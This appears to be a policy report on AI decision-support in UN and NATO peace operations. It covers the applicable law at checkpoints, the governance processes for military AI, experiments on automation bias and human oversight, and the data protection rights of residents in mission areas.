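If human rights law applies, the soldiers may stop the pickup, question the men, and search the vehicle if they have good reason. They may use lethal force only when they cannot otherwise protect someone from an imminent threat to life, and they should give a warning first if they can. The program's flag does not establish such a threat. If the driver then accelerates towards the soldiers, they may be entitled to fire because of his action, not the program's score.

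If the mission is a party to a conflict with the group, its soldiers may attack the group's fighters even before those fighters threaten anyone. But the soldiers must first distinguish fighters from civilians, and the bulletin requires them to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. It also forbids an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The flag can be part of the evidence that the men are fighters. But since the pickup is driving slowly towards a manned checkpoint, stopping it and looking inside is probably a feasible precaution, so the two bodies of law may lead to the same first step. Their results would differ more if the pickup were parked beside a known camp and a helicopter crew were watching it.

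In a third case, the mission is not a party to the conflict, but fighters attack the checkpoint and the soldiers defend themselves. The law of armed conflict can apply while they are fighting. Twenty minutes after the attackers withdraw, human rights law governs again, and soldiers who see the same pickup with the same score must again stop and search it. The mission's mandate and orders may be stricter than either body of law. A soldier who could lawfully attack a fighter may still have orders to shoot only in defence of herself, her unit or civilians.

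Whichever law applies, the soldiers should be cautious when the AI system flags a vehicle as carrying fighters. Few vehicles on the road carry them, so most flags will probably be false alarms, as with forecasts of rare attacks.

The wording on the screen also matters. An army at war may buy software that labels a vehicle "hostile", which a soldier can easily take as permission to attack. In a peace operation, a label such as "resembles a vehicle seen at the 4 May ambush" is better because it leaves the legal judgement to the soldier and identifies what she should check.

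### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers study the weapon's design, intended use and test results. They can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

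The duty to review weapons falls on states, so for most equipment in a peace operation the contributing country would have to do the review. Several of the largest contributors to UN missions, including Nepal, India and Pakistan, have not joined the Protocol. Neither have the United States and Türkiye, which both send troops to KFOR, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Only a minority of the states that have joined are known to have a standing review procedure, and they seldom publish their results. A force commander may therefore be unable to find out whether a battalion's drones have passed a review.

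It is even less clear who must review weapons that the UN buys itself. The 1999 bulletin prohibits poison gas, booby traps and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, among others, but it does not require anyone to examine new weapons before UN forces receive them. If the UN supplies a counter-drone system to a base where soldiers from four countries serve, each government could assume that the UN has checked it, though those that have joined the Protocol would arguably have to review it themselves.

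Decision-support software often gets no legal review, because a program that ranks villages or flags cars does not injure anyone and officials may buy it as office technology. Some lawyers argue that software counts as a means or method of warfare when it contributes directly to attacks. This argument is persuasive for a program that recommends targets, but it covers much less of what peace operations do. Peacekeepers are most likely to use tools such as patrol-route planners, which are the least likely to get a legal review because they are not weapons or, in most missions, tools of warfare.

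States could still review such tools voluntarily. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that some governments described their procurement and legal review practices at five regional consultations on military AI in 2025. Participants also worked through a fictional scenario in which they decided which assurances to demand before buying a decision-support system. The exercise highlighted how much accountability depends on a system's user interface and documentation, which a review limited to a weapon's lawfulness could easily overlook.

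### General Assembly resolutions and the Political Declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, 79/239, in December 2024. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, focusing on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. In a second resolution, in 2025, it arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva in 2026. This process covers the kind of software that missions use, but the resolutions are recommendations. They require the Secretary-General to organise reports and meetings, but place no duties on him concerning the AI in his own missions. The Assembly's disarmament committee negotiates these resolutions, while the Special Committee negotiates peacekeeping policy, which may be one reason the two subjects have remained so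 separate.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have since endorsed it. Of these texts, it has the most practical content for a checkpoint. Its definition of military AI covers decision-support systems as well as weapons and even payroll software. Endorsing states commit to testing systems for well-defined uses, having senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, and training staff not to simply trust the output. But the Declaration is voluntary, and only states endorse it. When a battalion from an endorsing state joins a UN mission, these commitments apply to it as its own government's policy, and the force commander has no right to enforce them.

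### The REAIM summits and a new UN forum

The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that calls for compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunctions. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only about 35 of some 85 countries endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands initiated, published non-binding recommendations in 2025.

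The REAIM texts cover far more than weapons, but they do not bind any government or organisation. In the consultations before the 2026 summit, Afina found that many states preferred to negotiate within the UN. The Latin American and Caribbean consultation covered law enforcement, border security and organised crime as well as armed forces, because the region's governments face their main security problems in those areas. A UN patrol's daily work has more in common with those tasks than with tank warfare, so rules from that discussion might suit a mission better.

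The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) set up a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026, with funding from all five major nuclear powers, as ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported. In October it announced a forum on military AI and said it was drafting guidelines for industry. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, argued that companies' design decisions determine whether a system can comply with international law. The guidelines will be voluntary, but the UN could require its own contractors to follow them.

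### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Only one of these processes might lead to a binding treaty on military AI. It concerns autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and makes decisions by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group had the task of formulating elements of a possible instrument. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

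At the review conference in Geneva that November, states gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States and Russia were among the states that blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted it. In the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

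No such instrument would cover the pickup case at the checkpoint, because a soldier decides how to respond to the flag. One could cover a counter-drone gun that fires by itself, depending on how states define the weapons and whether they exempt purely defensive ones.

If the instrument is binding, it could also affect the UN, even though only states are parties to the Convention. The 1999 bulletin requires UN forces to respect weapons bans and restrictions in "the relevant instruments of international humanitarian law", and the Convention's existing protocols cover several of the bulletin's examples, such as booby traps and incendiary weapons. A new protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore apply to UN soldiers through the bulletin when they fight as combatants, though a voluntary framework probably could not.

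### Defence exclusions in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act is binding law with penalties, but it exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so a radio translation tool on general sale does not become exempt just because a peacekeeper uses it. The Act still has little direct effect on missions, because it mainly governs AI that companies sell or organisations use within the Union. A mission in South Sudan might benefit indirectly if a European supplier had already documented and tested its product for customers in the Union.

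The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes "matters relating to national defence". Peacekeeping does not obviously fall under this exclusion, since a battalion using an image classifier in the Central African Republic is not defending the country that sent it. Governments would probably rely on the exclusion anyway, because their defence ministries own the equipment. Only states and the European Union can join the convention, so the UN and NATO cannot.

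The table applies the same three questions to all six. Its last column refers to rules written specifically for peace operations.

| Text or process | Does it bind the UN or NATO? | Does it cover software that is not a weapon? | Rules for peace operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | No, apart from reporting tasks for the Secretary-General | Yes | None |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes, including decision support | None |
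| REAIM summit documents | No | Yes | None |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | No; a binding protocol could reach UN forces through the 1999 bulletin | No | None |
| EU AI Act | Hardly, for missions outside the Union | Yes, unless the purpose is exclusively military | None |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Yes, except in national defence | None |

### Is existing law enough?

At the Geneva conference, Russia argued that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous technologies. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. A serious legal argument supports their side, regardless of military powers' interests. The law regulates what people do, whatever tools they use. A commander who orders an attack on the pickup without checking who is inside has failed to take feasible precautions, whether the wrong information came from an informant or a classifier. Detailed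 rules on software could also be out of date within a few years, and a manufacturer might treat anything the rules omit as permitted.

Most governments at the conference took the opposite view, that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. A commander can question an informant about what he saw and whether he has a grudge. If a program gives her only a score, she can't weigh the evidence as the duty of precaution assumes she can. The law requires care in an attack, but it does not set an acceptable error rate or require the force to record what the screen showed, so investigators may be unable to tell whether she was careful.

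Existing law is fairly clear for the soldiers at the checkpoint once they know which body of law applies, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would add little for them. Existing law offers much less guidance to the officials who choose the software, set its threshold and decide when to retest it. The Political Declaration addresses some of those decisions, so making its commitments a condition of deployment would probably do more for peace operations than any likely result of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

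Existing law is weakest where peacekeepers fail to act. If a program rates a village as safe and no patrol goes there, the peacekeepers have not carried out an attack, so the rules on attacks do not apply. Human rights law can require a state to take reasonable steps against a real and immediate risk to life that its officials knew or should have known about. It is uncertain how far this duty extends to a UN mission with a few hundred soldiers in a large province, and software makes it harder to establish what the mission knew. If the program put the risk at 40 per cent but nobody opened the alert, an inquiry would have to decide whether the mission knew about the risk.

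## Do human decision-makers catch the machine's mistakes?

Most rules on AI in peace operations rely on a person to check the software's output. The UN's ethical principles, for instance, let an officer override a wrong rating, but she must first recognise that it is wrong. In experiments, soldiers follow a computer's bad advice less often than many critics expect, but they also disregard good advice. There is much less evidence on whether people notice when a system fails to raise an alarm, which can leave a village without a patrol.

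### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, for example by searching an innocent driver's car because the system flagged it. It can also cause errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it.

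Both over-reliance on automation and aversion to it have cost lives. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) adds that established practice favoured the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of aversion. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

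### Experiments with soldiers and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer, then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make mission staff more likely to defer to it. But the survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and switching is only a mistake if the advice is wrong.

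In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. These shares include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

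Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably too high. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count apparently includes rounds in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer was counted as rejecting good advice.

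Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Among the young civilians, the rates were nearly the same. This result may be useful to a mission, because telling users how well a system has been tested takes little effort and trained users may take it into account.

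Israeli personnel were also wary of AI advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 members of the Israeli military. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

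However, they measured willingness to approve, not the ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) pointed to a passage in the paper about reports from Gaza that many operators approved suggestions from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried checks were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required. If the reports are right, working conditions could explain the contrast, since people in an experiment have no queue of targets and no superior waiting for an answer.

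An Australian experiment comes closest to a patrol's situation. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 officer cadets in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun in 2024. The cadets had to protect colleagues in an area where civilians also carried weapons, and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger. In some clips, labels made to look like AI output named the objects on screen, sometimes wrongly.

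The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. In one set of clips, the cadets made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore every label. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

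*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about when they would trust AI in strategic decisions. Their trust rose when the use was non-lethal, the system was precise, people kept some control and an international body supervised it. Several of these conditions describe a UN mission, so officers may trust a village forecast more readily than a target list. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether they would also check the forecast less carefully.

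There is even less evidence on language models. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning and command exercises for several years, but that its effect on people's thinking and decisions is "unexplored".

None of these experiments took place in a peace operation. The table compares their settings with the work of a mission.

| Experiment | Similar to a peace mission | Different from a peace mission |
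|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Many nationalities, mostly with little knowledge of AI | Civilians with seconds to identify an aircraft |
| Kahn and colleagues | Future junior officers | They could check the answer against a picture guide |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Replica of a real system, with civilians at risk | Participants approved strikes |
| Dobos and colleagues | Armed civilians nearby and a strict rule on opening fire | Participants could see the person themselves |
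| Lushenko | Non-lethal uses and international supervision | Opinions about AI, with no errors to catch |

The biggest difference is that a duty officer usually cannot see the village and has to judge a forecast from reports that may be days old. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their design could not test for errors of omission.

### An invented example: 10,000 village-weeks

Suppose a mission watches 200 villages for 50 weeks, or 10,000 village-weeks, and attackers strike in 100 of them. A model flags 80 per cent of the attacks in advance, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 village-weeks without an attack.

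| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are right, or about 14 per cent. The model is still informative, because the risk of an attack is about one in seven when it raises an alarm, compared with one in 100 overall. A supplier's claim about overall accuracy would obscure both facts. The model is right in about 95 per cent of village-weeks, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99 per cent and miss every attack.

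The duty officer gets 11 or 12 alarms a week, and one or two are right. If the errors are independent, the chance that any ten alarms in a row are all false is 22 per cent. After a few bad weeks she may stop opening the alarms.

When the model raises no alarm for a village, it is right 99.8 per cent of the time. The officer therefore learns to trust it in those cases while doubting its alarms, although an attack comes without warning every two and a half weeks on average. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The officer could thus show algorithm aversion when the model raises an alarm and automation bias when it does not.

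Patrols also make the alarms harder to judge. If attackers turn back when they see peacekeepers arrive, the mission's records will show an alarm with no attack, and the officer may wrongly conclude that the alarm was false.

Now suppose she has six spare patrols a week, or 300 over the period. If she picks among the alarms at random, the patrols will go to about 42 of the 100 attacks, but to none of the 20 that the model missed. Random patrols without the model would go to about three attacks, though a fairer comparison would be with patrols that experienced staff choose without the model.

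A more sensitive setting could make things worse. If the model caught 90 attacks but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of quiet weeks, it would raise 1,080 alarms. The same 300 patrols would then reach only 25 attacks. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to know how many patrols the mission has.

Telephoning a local contact after each alarm could help more. Suppose the contact confirms the danger for three quarters of the true alarms and one fifth of the false ones. That leaves 159 alarms, of which 60 are right. The officer can send a patrol to all of them and still have 141 patrols for other villages, including those that worry local staff but that the model has not flagged. At 20 minutes a call, the checks take about four hours a week.

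But the calls also lead her to set aside 20 correct alarms, so some of the spare patrols should go to villages where the contact heard nothing. The calls would help much less if the model already included the contact's earlier reports, because the officer would then hear the same rumour twice and mistake it for confirmation.

### What she needs in order to check

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on four years of work by the NATO research group HFM-330. In the group's working description, people have control of an AI system if they can make informed choices early enough to influence it, whether to achieve an effect or to prevent an unwanted one. An earlier NATO team identified six dimensions of control, each a matter of degree. The table applies them to the duty officer.

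| Dimension of control | What the duty officer would need |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Permission to ignore an alarm, or to send a patrol where there is none |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | A way to have the threshold raised when patrols run short |
| Time | Enough time to ring a contact before the patrols leave |
| Understanding of the situation | Recent reports from the village itself |
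| Understanding of the system | The knowledge that one alarm in seven is right and one attack in five comes without an alarm |
| Ability to predict the system's behaviour | A warning that forecasts get worse in the rainy season, when fewer reports arrive |

Boardman and McNeish add that when people cannot supervise a system as it runs, they can exercise control in advance, for example by limiting where and when it operates. A force commander could order that no village go more than three weeks without a patrol, whatever the model predicts. This would protect some villages that the model misses, even when the duty officer is tired.

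AutoPractices, Ingvild Bode's research project at the University of Southern Denmark, collected more detailed advice. Its team surveyed and interviewed experts, including soldiers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, and 47 people took part in all. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) sorts their suggestions into eight themes. It was followed by a toolkit for policymakers, developers and users, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026). The suggestions are expert opinion, so they are a better guide to what a mission could try than to how many errors each measure would prevent.

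The experts wanted limits on speed so that users have time to assess an output and override it, except in emergencies such as an incoming missile. A forecast for next week is not an emergency, so a mission could show the officer when the patrol has to leave instead of a flashing alert that makes an immediate answer seem necessary.

They also recommended that designers give users ways to compare an output with other sources. Each alarm could give the duty officer the phone number of a liaison assistant who knows the village and a link to the original reports. She could then read what the model used and ask the assistant for information it may have lacked.

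The experts thought training should be continuous and cover the technology, people's own biases, and law and ethics. They also wanted exercises with unexpected situations. Peacekeeping contingents rotate regularly, so a mission would have to repeat the training for each new group. The Australian result suggests that a general warning about errors may not help, because users may respond by ignoring everything. It would be better to show users a past month of forecasts beside what happened, including the attacks the forecasts missed.

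An officer with the authority to reject a machine's alarm may still hesitate if rejecting it is riskier for her than accepting it. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to avoid feeling guilty if things go wrong. A mission can accidentally encourage this deference if it asks for a written reason only when an officer rejects an alarm, because that gives her an incentive to accept the next one. It should ask for a short reason whether she accepts or rejects the alarm.

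Logs are needed to find out whether any of this works. A useful log would record the model version, the threshold, what the officer saw, how long she took, what she decided and what happened in the village. If it shows that she closed 40 alarms in four minutes, she can't have checked them. One of the experts in Nadibaidze's map warned against letting such records turn into extensive surveillance of staff, who might then start working to make the log look good.

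Developers also need to hear about mistakes. The experts suggested contracts that entitle users to changes at no extra cost if the system's behaviour drifts and weakens human control. They called for an organisation in which people can report errors "without restraint". A duty officer is unlikely to report that she ignored a correct alarm if the report goes into her performance appraisal.

### The staff who connect developers and users

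Someone has to put these conditions in place. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation "integrators". They explain the users' work to the developers and the system's limits to the users. In a mission, the integrator might be a civilian data officer who installs the model, arranges the map and teaches duty officers to read it.

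Müller and colleagues write about government decisions to go to war, but several of the problems they describe could occur in a mission. Developers often know little about military or political work, and users often know little about the technology. Integrators may also have less power than the people they advise, who can overrule them or end their contracts, and this may keep them silent. For example, a data officer on a six-month contract may know that the model has received no reports from one district since a bridge collapsed, but not want to interrupt a colonel's briefing to say so.

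Users may also want less information than they need. Müller and colleagues mention American military planning software from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter their plans instead of the richer but more complex method it offered. A duty officer may likewise prefer a red dot on a map to a 14 per cent risk with a note on missing reports, because the dot is quicker to read, even though it gives her nothing to check.

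Another problem is that nobody can know how a different decision on war would have turned out. A mission is better placed, since it could compare hundreds of forecasts a year with what happened and count the attacks that came without an alarm.

The article proposes ten "pillars" of responsible integration, from initial planning and data handling to documentation, feedback and emergency plans. It recommends compulsory induction training for integrators, organised discussions between them and the users, and minimum standards for their responsibilities. It also calls for organisations to treat integration as safety-critical work rather than a junior technical job. Its case rests more on argument and historical examples than on experiments, but it fits the UN well because the officials who supply a mission's software are in a different department from those who direct its operations.

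### Is human oversight mostly nominal?

Many critics doubt that a person in the loop changes much. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control" as the risk that an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy its policy or to serve as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she could not influence. Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort oversight and accountability. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly argues that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, judgement becomes a matter of procedure.

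In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes how AI may determine which options reach a commander, much as a map's default settings can hide incidents. Even a careful officer cannot solve this problem alone. In the invented example, the officer could check every alarm carefully and never think about the 20 attacks that came without one.

The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel support a more hopeful view of the people involved. Bode (2026) argued at a UN meeting in June that governments can counter the risk that human control will be only nominal by taking human agency into account when they govern military AI. AutoPractices defines agency as people's ability to understand and foresee what a system does, decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use.

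Design can help, though more explanation is not always better. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security, explanations also led people in the Israeli study to evaluate the system's advice more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best made users think about an output and verify it independently.

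Better checking by individuals may not be enough. Lushenko cites studies in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. An officer who wrongly rejects good alarms could make a useful model worse, so a mission should measure the results of the officer and the model together. Kahn and colleagues caution that standing procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The fault would then lie with the commanders who wrote the procedures, and training the duty officer would not correct it.

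People probably defer to machines in organisations that reward speed and give staff no independent information. Critics are less convincing when they assume that people will defer under any conditions. Peace operations have an advantage because many of their decisions can wait while someone checks by telephone. A mission could test its oversight by replaying a past month's records for its duty officers, with some alarms removed and some false ones added, and counting how many of the changes they catch.

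## What protects the people whose data missions collect?

When a duty officer phones someone to check an alarm, the call also creates a record about the person who answers. The UN gives people clearer rights over such records than NATO does. Its data protection rules let them ask what it holds about them and request corrections, though officials can refuse on broad grounds. NATO has no comparable public procedure for people who live where it operates. Neither organisation offers much recourse to a village that a program has wrongly rated. Protection also weakens once information passes from the mission to a host army, a company or an archive.

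### What missions learn, and what AI adds

In an invented example, a woman who sells tea in a market town in Ituri, in eastern Congo, tells a mission liaison assistant which road armed men took the night before. The assistant writes down her phone number so the duty officer can call her. A drone on its way to a flooded road films her house. Months earlier, she had phoned a radio programme to complain about soldiers, and the mission's software transcribed the broadcast.

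Missions may also hold public social media posts, lists of meeting attendees, and photographs or fingerprints of former fighters in disarmament programmes. According to Open Canada, the UN first tested drones in the Congo in 2006 and has increasingly used them since.

Someone would need days to connect these records while they sit in separate files, but a program that matches phone numbers, voices and places could do it in seconds. It could also infer things the tea seller never told anyone. Her name, accent and home village may suggest whether she is Hema or Lendu, two communities with a history of violence between them, and her complaint on the radio may suggest which side she favours. If the guess is right and the file leaks, an armed group learns who informed on it, while a wrong guess may lead soldiers to treat her as a supporter of people she fears. Deleting her name would not help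 much if only one tea stall faces that road, because the location would still identify her.

Challenges Forum argues that because American companies dominate AI, the data, reasoning and recommendations of tools built on their systems are biased. Missions that adopt such tools uncritically are likely to distort their early warnings and apply poorly informed assumptions about gender and culture. For example, a language model trained mostly on English text might misread a line from a song about cattle raiding as a threat, or miss a real threat phrased as a proverb.

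Few error rates have been published for the languages and groups in mission areas. The UN has released none for Unite Wave, its radio tool. A useful test would compare error rates across languages, because if the tool makes more mistakes in Lendu than in French, Lendu speakers will face more of the false alarms. It should also count wrong names and places separately, because a transcript with 95 per cent of its words right can still contain the wrong village name.

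Error rates are better documented for face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face-matching programs wrongly matched photographs of people from East and West Africa more often than photographs of Eastern Europeans, often by a factor of ten or more and in some comparisons by a factor of about a hundred. Programs have improved since, and there is no clear public sign that UN missions use face recognition at checkpoints. But suppose 2,000 people a day passed a checkpoint where a program compared each of them with 50 wanted men. If one comparison in a million gave a false match, soldiers would stop an innocent person about every ten days. If the rate were a hundred times higher for local faces, they would stop about ten a day.

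### The UN's data protection rules

The Secretary-General issued binding rules on personal data for the whole Secretariat, including its field missions, in March 2024. They build on principles that UN organisations adopted in 2018. The head of each entity is normally its "data steward"; in a mission, this is the head of mission (United Nations, 2024). The steward must specify why the mission processes personal data, keep the data accurate, and delete what it no longer needs.

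Ethnic origin, political opinions and biometric data count as sensitive. A program's inference that a tea seller is ethnically Lendu probably counts too, because the definition covers information "in any form" that relates to an identifiable person.

The steward must carry out an impact assessment before the mission uses AI to process data that the bulletin covers, processes sensitive data or merges data sets on a large scale. The assessment must weigh the benefits against the possible harm to individuals and groups, and consider not processing the data. This gives a head of mission a duty over analytical AI that the UN's other AI texts do not clearly impose. But the steward does not have to publish the assessment, consult residents or measure the program's error rate.

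If the tea seller wanted to know what the mission holds about her, she would have to go through several steps.

1. She sends a request to a central office in the Secretariat, which normally advertises the procedure on UN websites and consent forms. She has to explain why she thinks the UN has data about her.
2. The Chief Data Protection and Privacy Officer passes the request to the head of mission.
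3. The head of mission decides. The tea seller can ask for a copy of her data, for its source, and for the mission to correct it, delete it or stop using it, but she must show that each request is well founded.
4. If the answer is no, she usually has 30 days to ask for a review. A committee of UN staff makes a recommendation, and the Under-Secretary-General for management takes the final decision.

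These are real rights, and few armies offer people abroad anything like them, but they are hard to use from a market in Ituri. A woman there may have no internet connection, may not read the language of the form, and has no reason to suspect that a program has linked her radio call to her phone number.

The head of mission can also refuse a request that would impair the mandate, endanger anyone's security or be too onerous for the staff available. The mission can refuse solely because the data belong to a human rights investigation or because it owes someone confidentiality. Some of these grounds protect other residents. If a militia commander could find out who had reported him, people would be afraid to report anything. But a mission short of staff could use these grounds to turn down almost anyone, and it has to give reasons only "whenever possible and appropriate". The UN conducts the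 review itself. For people who are not staff, the bulletin leaves any further challenge to be governed by a contract or a separate set of rules.

Three features of the bulletin are poorly suited to AI. One is the United Nations' definition of automated decision-making as a decision made without review or intervention by a person. If an officer clicks "approve" after two seconds, the decision arguably falls outside this definition, so the mission need not notify the tea seller of it as an automated decision.

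The right to correct data also works better for facts than for inferences. A driver can show the car's papers to prove that a recorded number plate is wrong, but the tea seller can't easily disprove an estimate that she is 70 per cent likely to sympathise with a militia.

Finally, the rights belong to individuals. The bulletin recognises that information can endanger a group without naming anyone, and an AI risk rating for a village would be an example. The mission must assess the harm such a rating could cause. But only people whose personal data are involved can request a correction, so residents who learn that the mission has rated their village as a militia base have no procedure for contesting it.

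The UN was still building the system in early 2025, when it advertised for a Data Protection and Privacy Officer to help put the programme into operation. The internal auditors may check compliance but need not do so at fixed intervals.

### Human rights checks on digital technology

The Secretary-General's 2024 guidance on human rights due diligence for digital technology is broader than the data rules. It covers a tool from design to disposal, and any human right the tool might affect. Due diligence here means looking for possible harm in advance, acting on it and tracking the results. The guidance is meant to help UN organisations, and it creates no rights that a resident could invoke.

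Under a June 2023 draft of the UN human rights office's *UN Secretary-General's Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023), organisations ask whether they cause a harm, contribute to it or are only linked to it. In an example close to peacekeeping, a UN organisation gives biometric equipment to a police force that uses it to track human rights defenders. The organisation has contributed to the abuse, so it should stop supplying the equipment, press the police to end the abuse, and consider some form of remedy for the people affected.

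The draft also tells organisations to consult the people a technology may affect and to start with the most severe risks. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can repair it. A leaked list of informants ranks very high by that measure, even if it has only twelve names, because nobody can make them secret again. An organisation that keeps using a risky technology for lack of an alternative should make sure that people can reach a complaints process.

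Some of the draft's wording later became softer. In its checklist, organisations should "prevent, mitigate and appropriately redress" harm. The summary of the final guidance in *Human rights due diligence*, a page by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, adds "where applicable" before redress. In the draft, engagement with affected people should inform the work. The summary changes this to "efforts to identify and engage" them, so a mission could meet the later version by trying to reach the tea sellers, even if it failed. However, the summary includes attention to gender among the minimum requirements, which the draft's list did not.

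Participants in the Internet Governance Forum's public session on the draft, *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2023), had asked for something firmer. The session report called for independent assessment, transparency and effective enforcement. Two years later, Challenges Forum still described the UN's impact assessments, due diligence and accountability mechanisms for technology as nascent.

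### NATO's human security policy and agreements with host states

NATO leaders adopted human security principles at their 2022 summit in Madrid. These bring together NATO's work on the protection of civilians, children in armed conflict, sexual violence, human trafficking and cultural property. They give a KFOR planner good reason to ask how a vehicle-flagging program would affect people in a Kosovo town, for example whether women would avoid a clinic because soldiers photograph every car on the road to it. But the principles are instructions for planning and do not entitle the driver of a flagged car to see the entry, correct it or object.

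Kosovo has a data protection law and an agency to enforce it, but KFOR's immunity keeps local authorities from applying the law to the force. The driver could write to the government whose soldiers stopped the car. The response would depend on that country's rules for military data, and 33 countries contribute troops to KFOR.

A status agreement governs a UN mission's relations with the host state, including matters such as immunity, freedom of movement and the use of radio frequencies. Missions find that these agreements help clarify roles and obligations, according to UN Peacekeeping's *A4P 7th progress report*. The agreements are between the UN and the host government, so residents are not parties to them.

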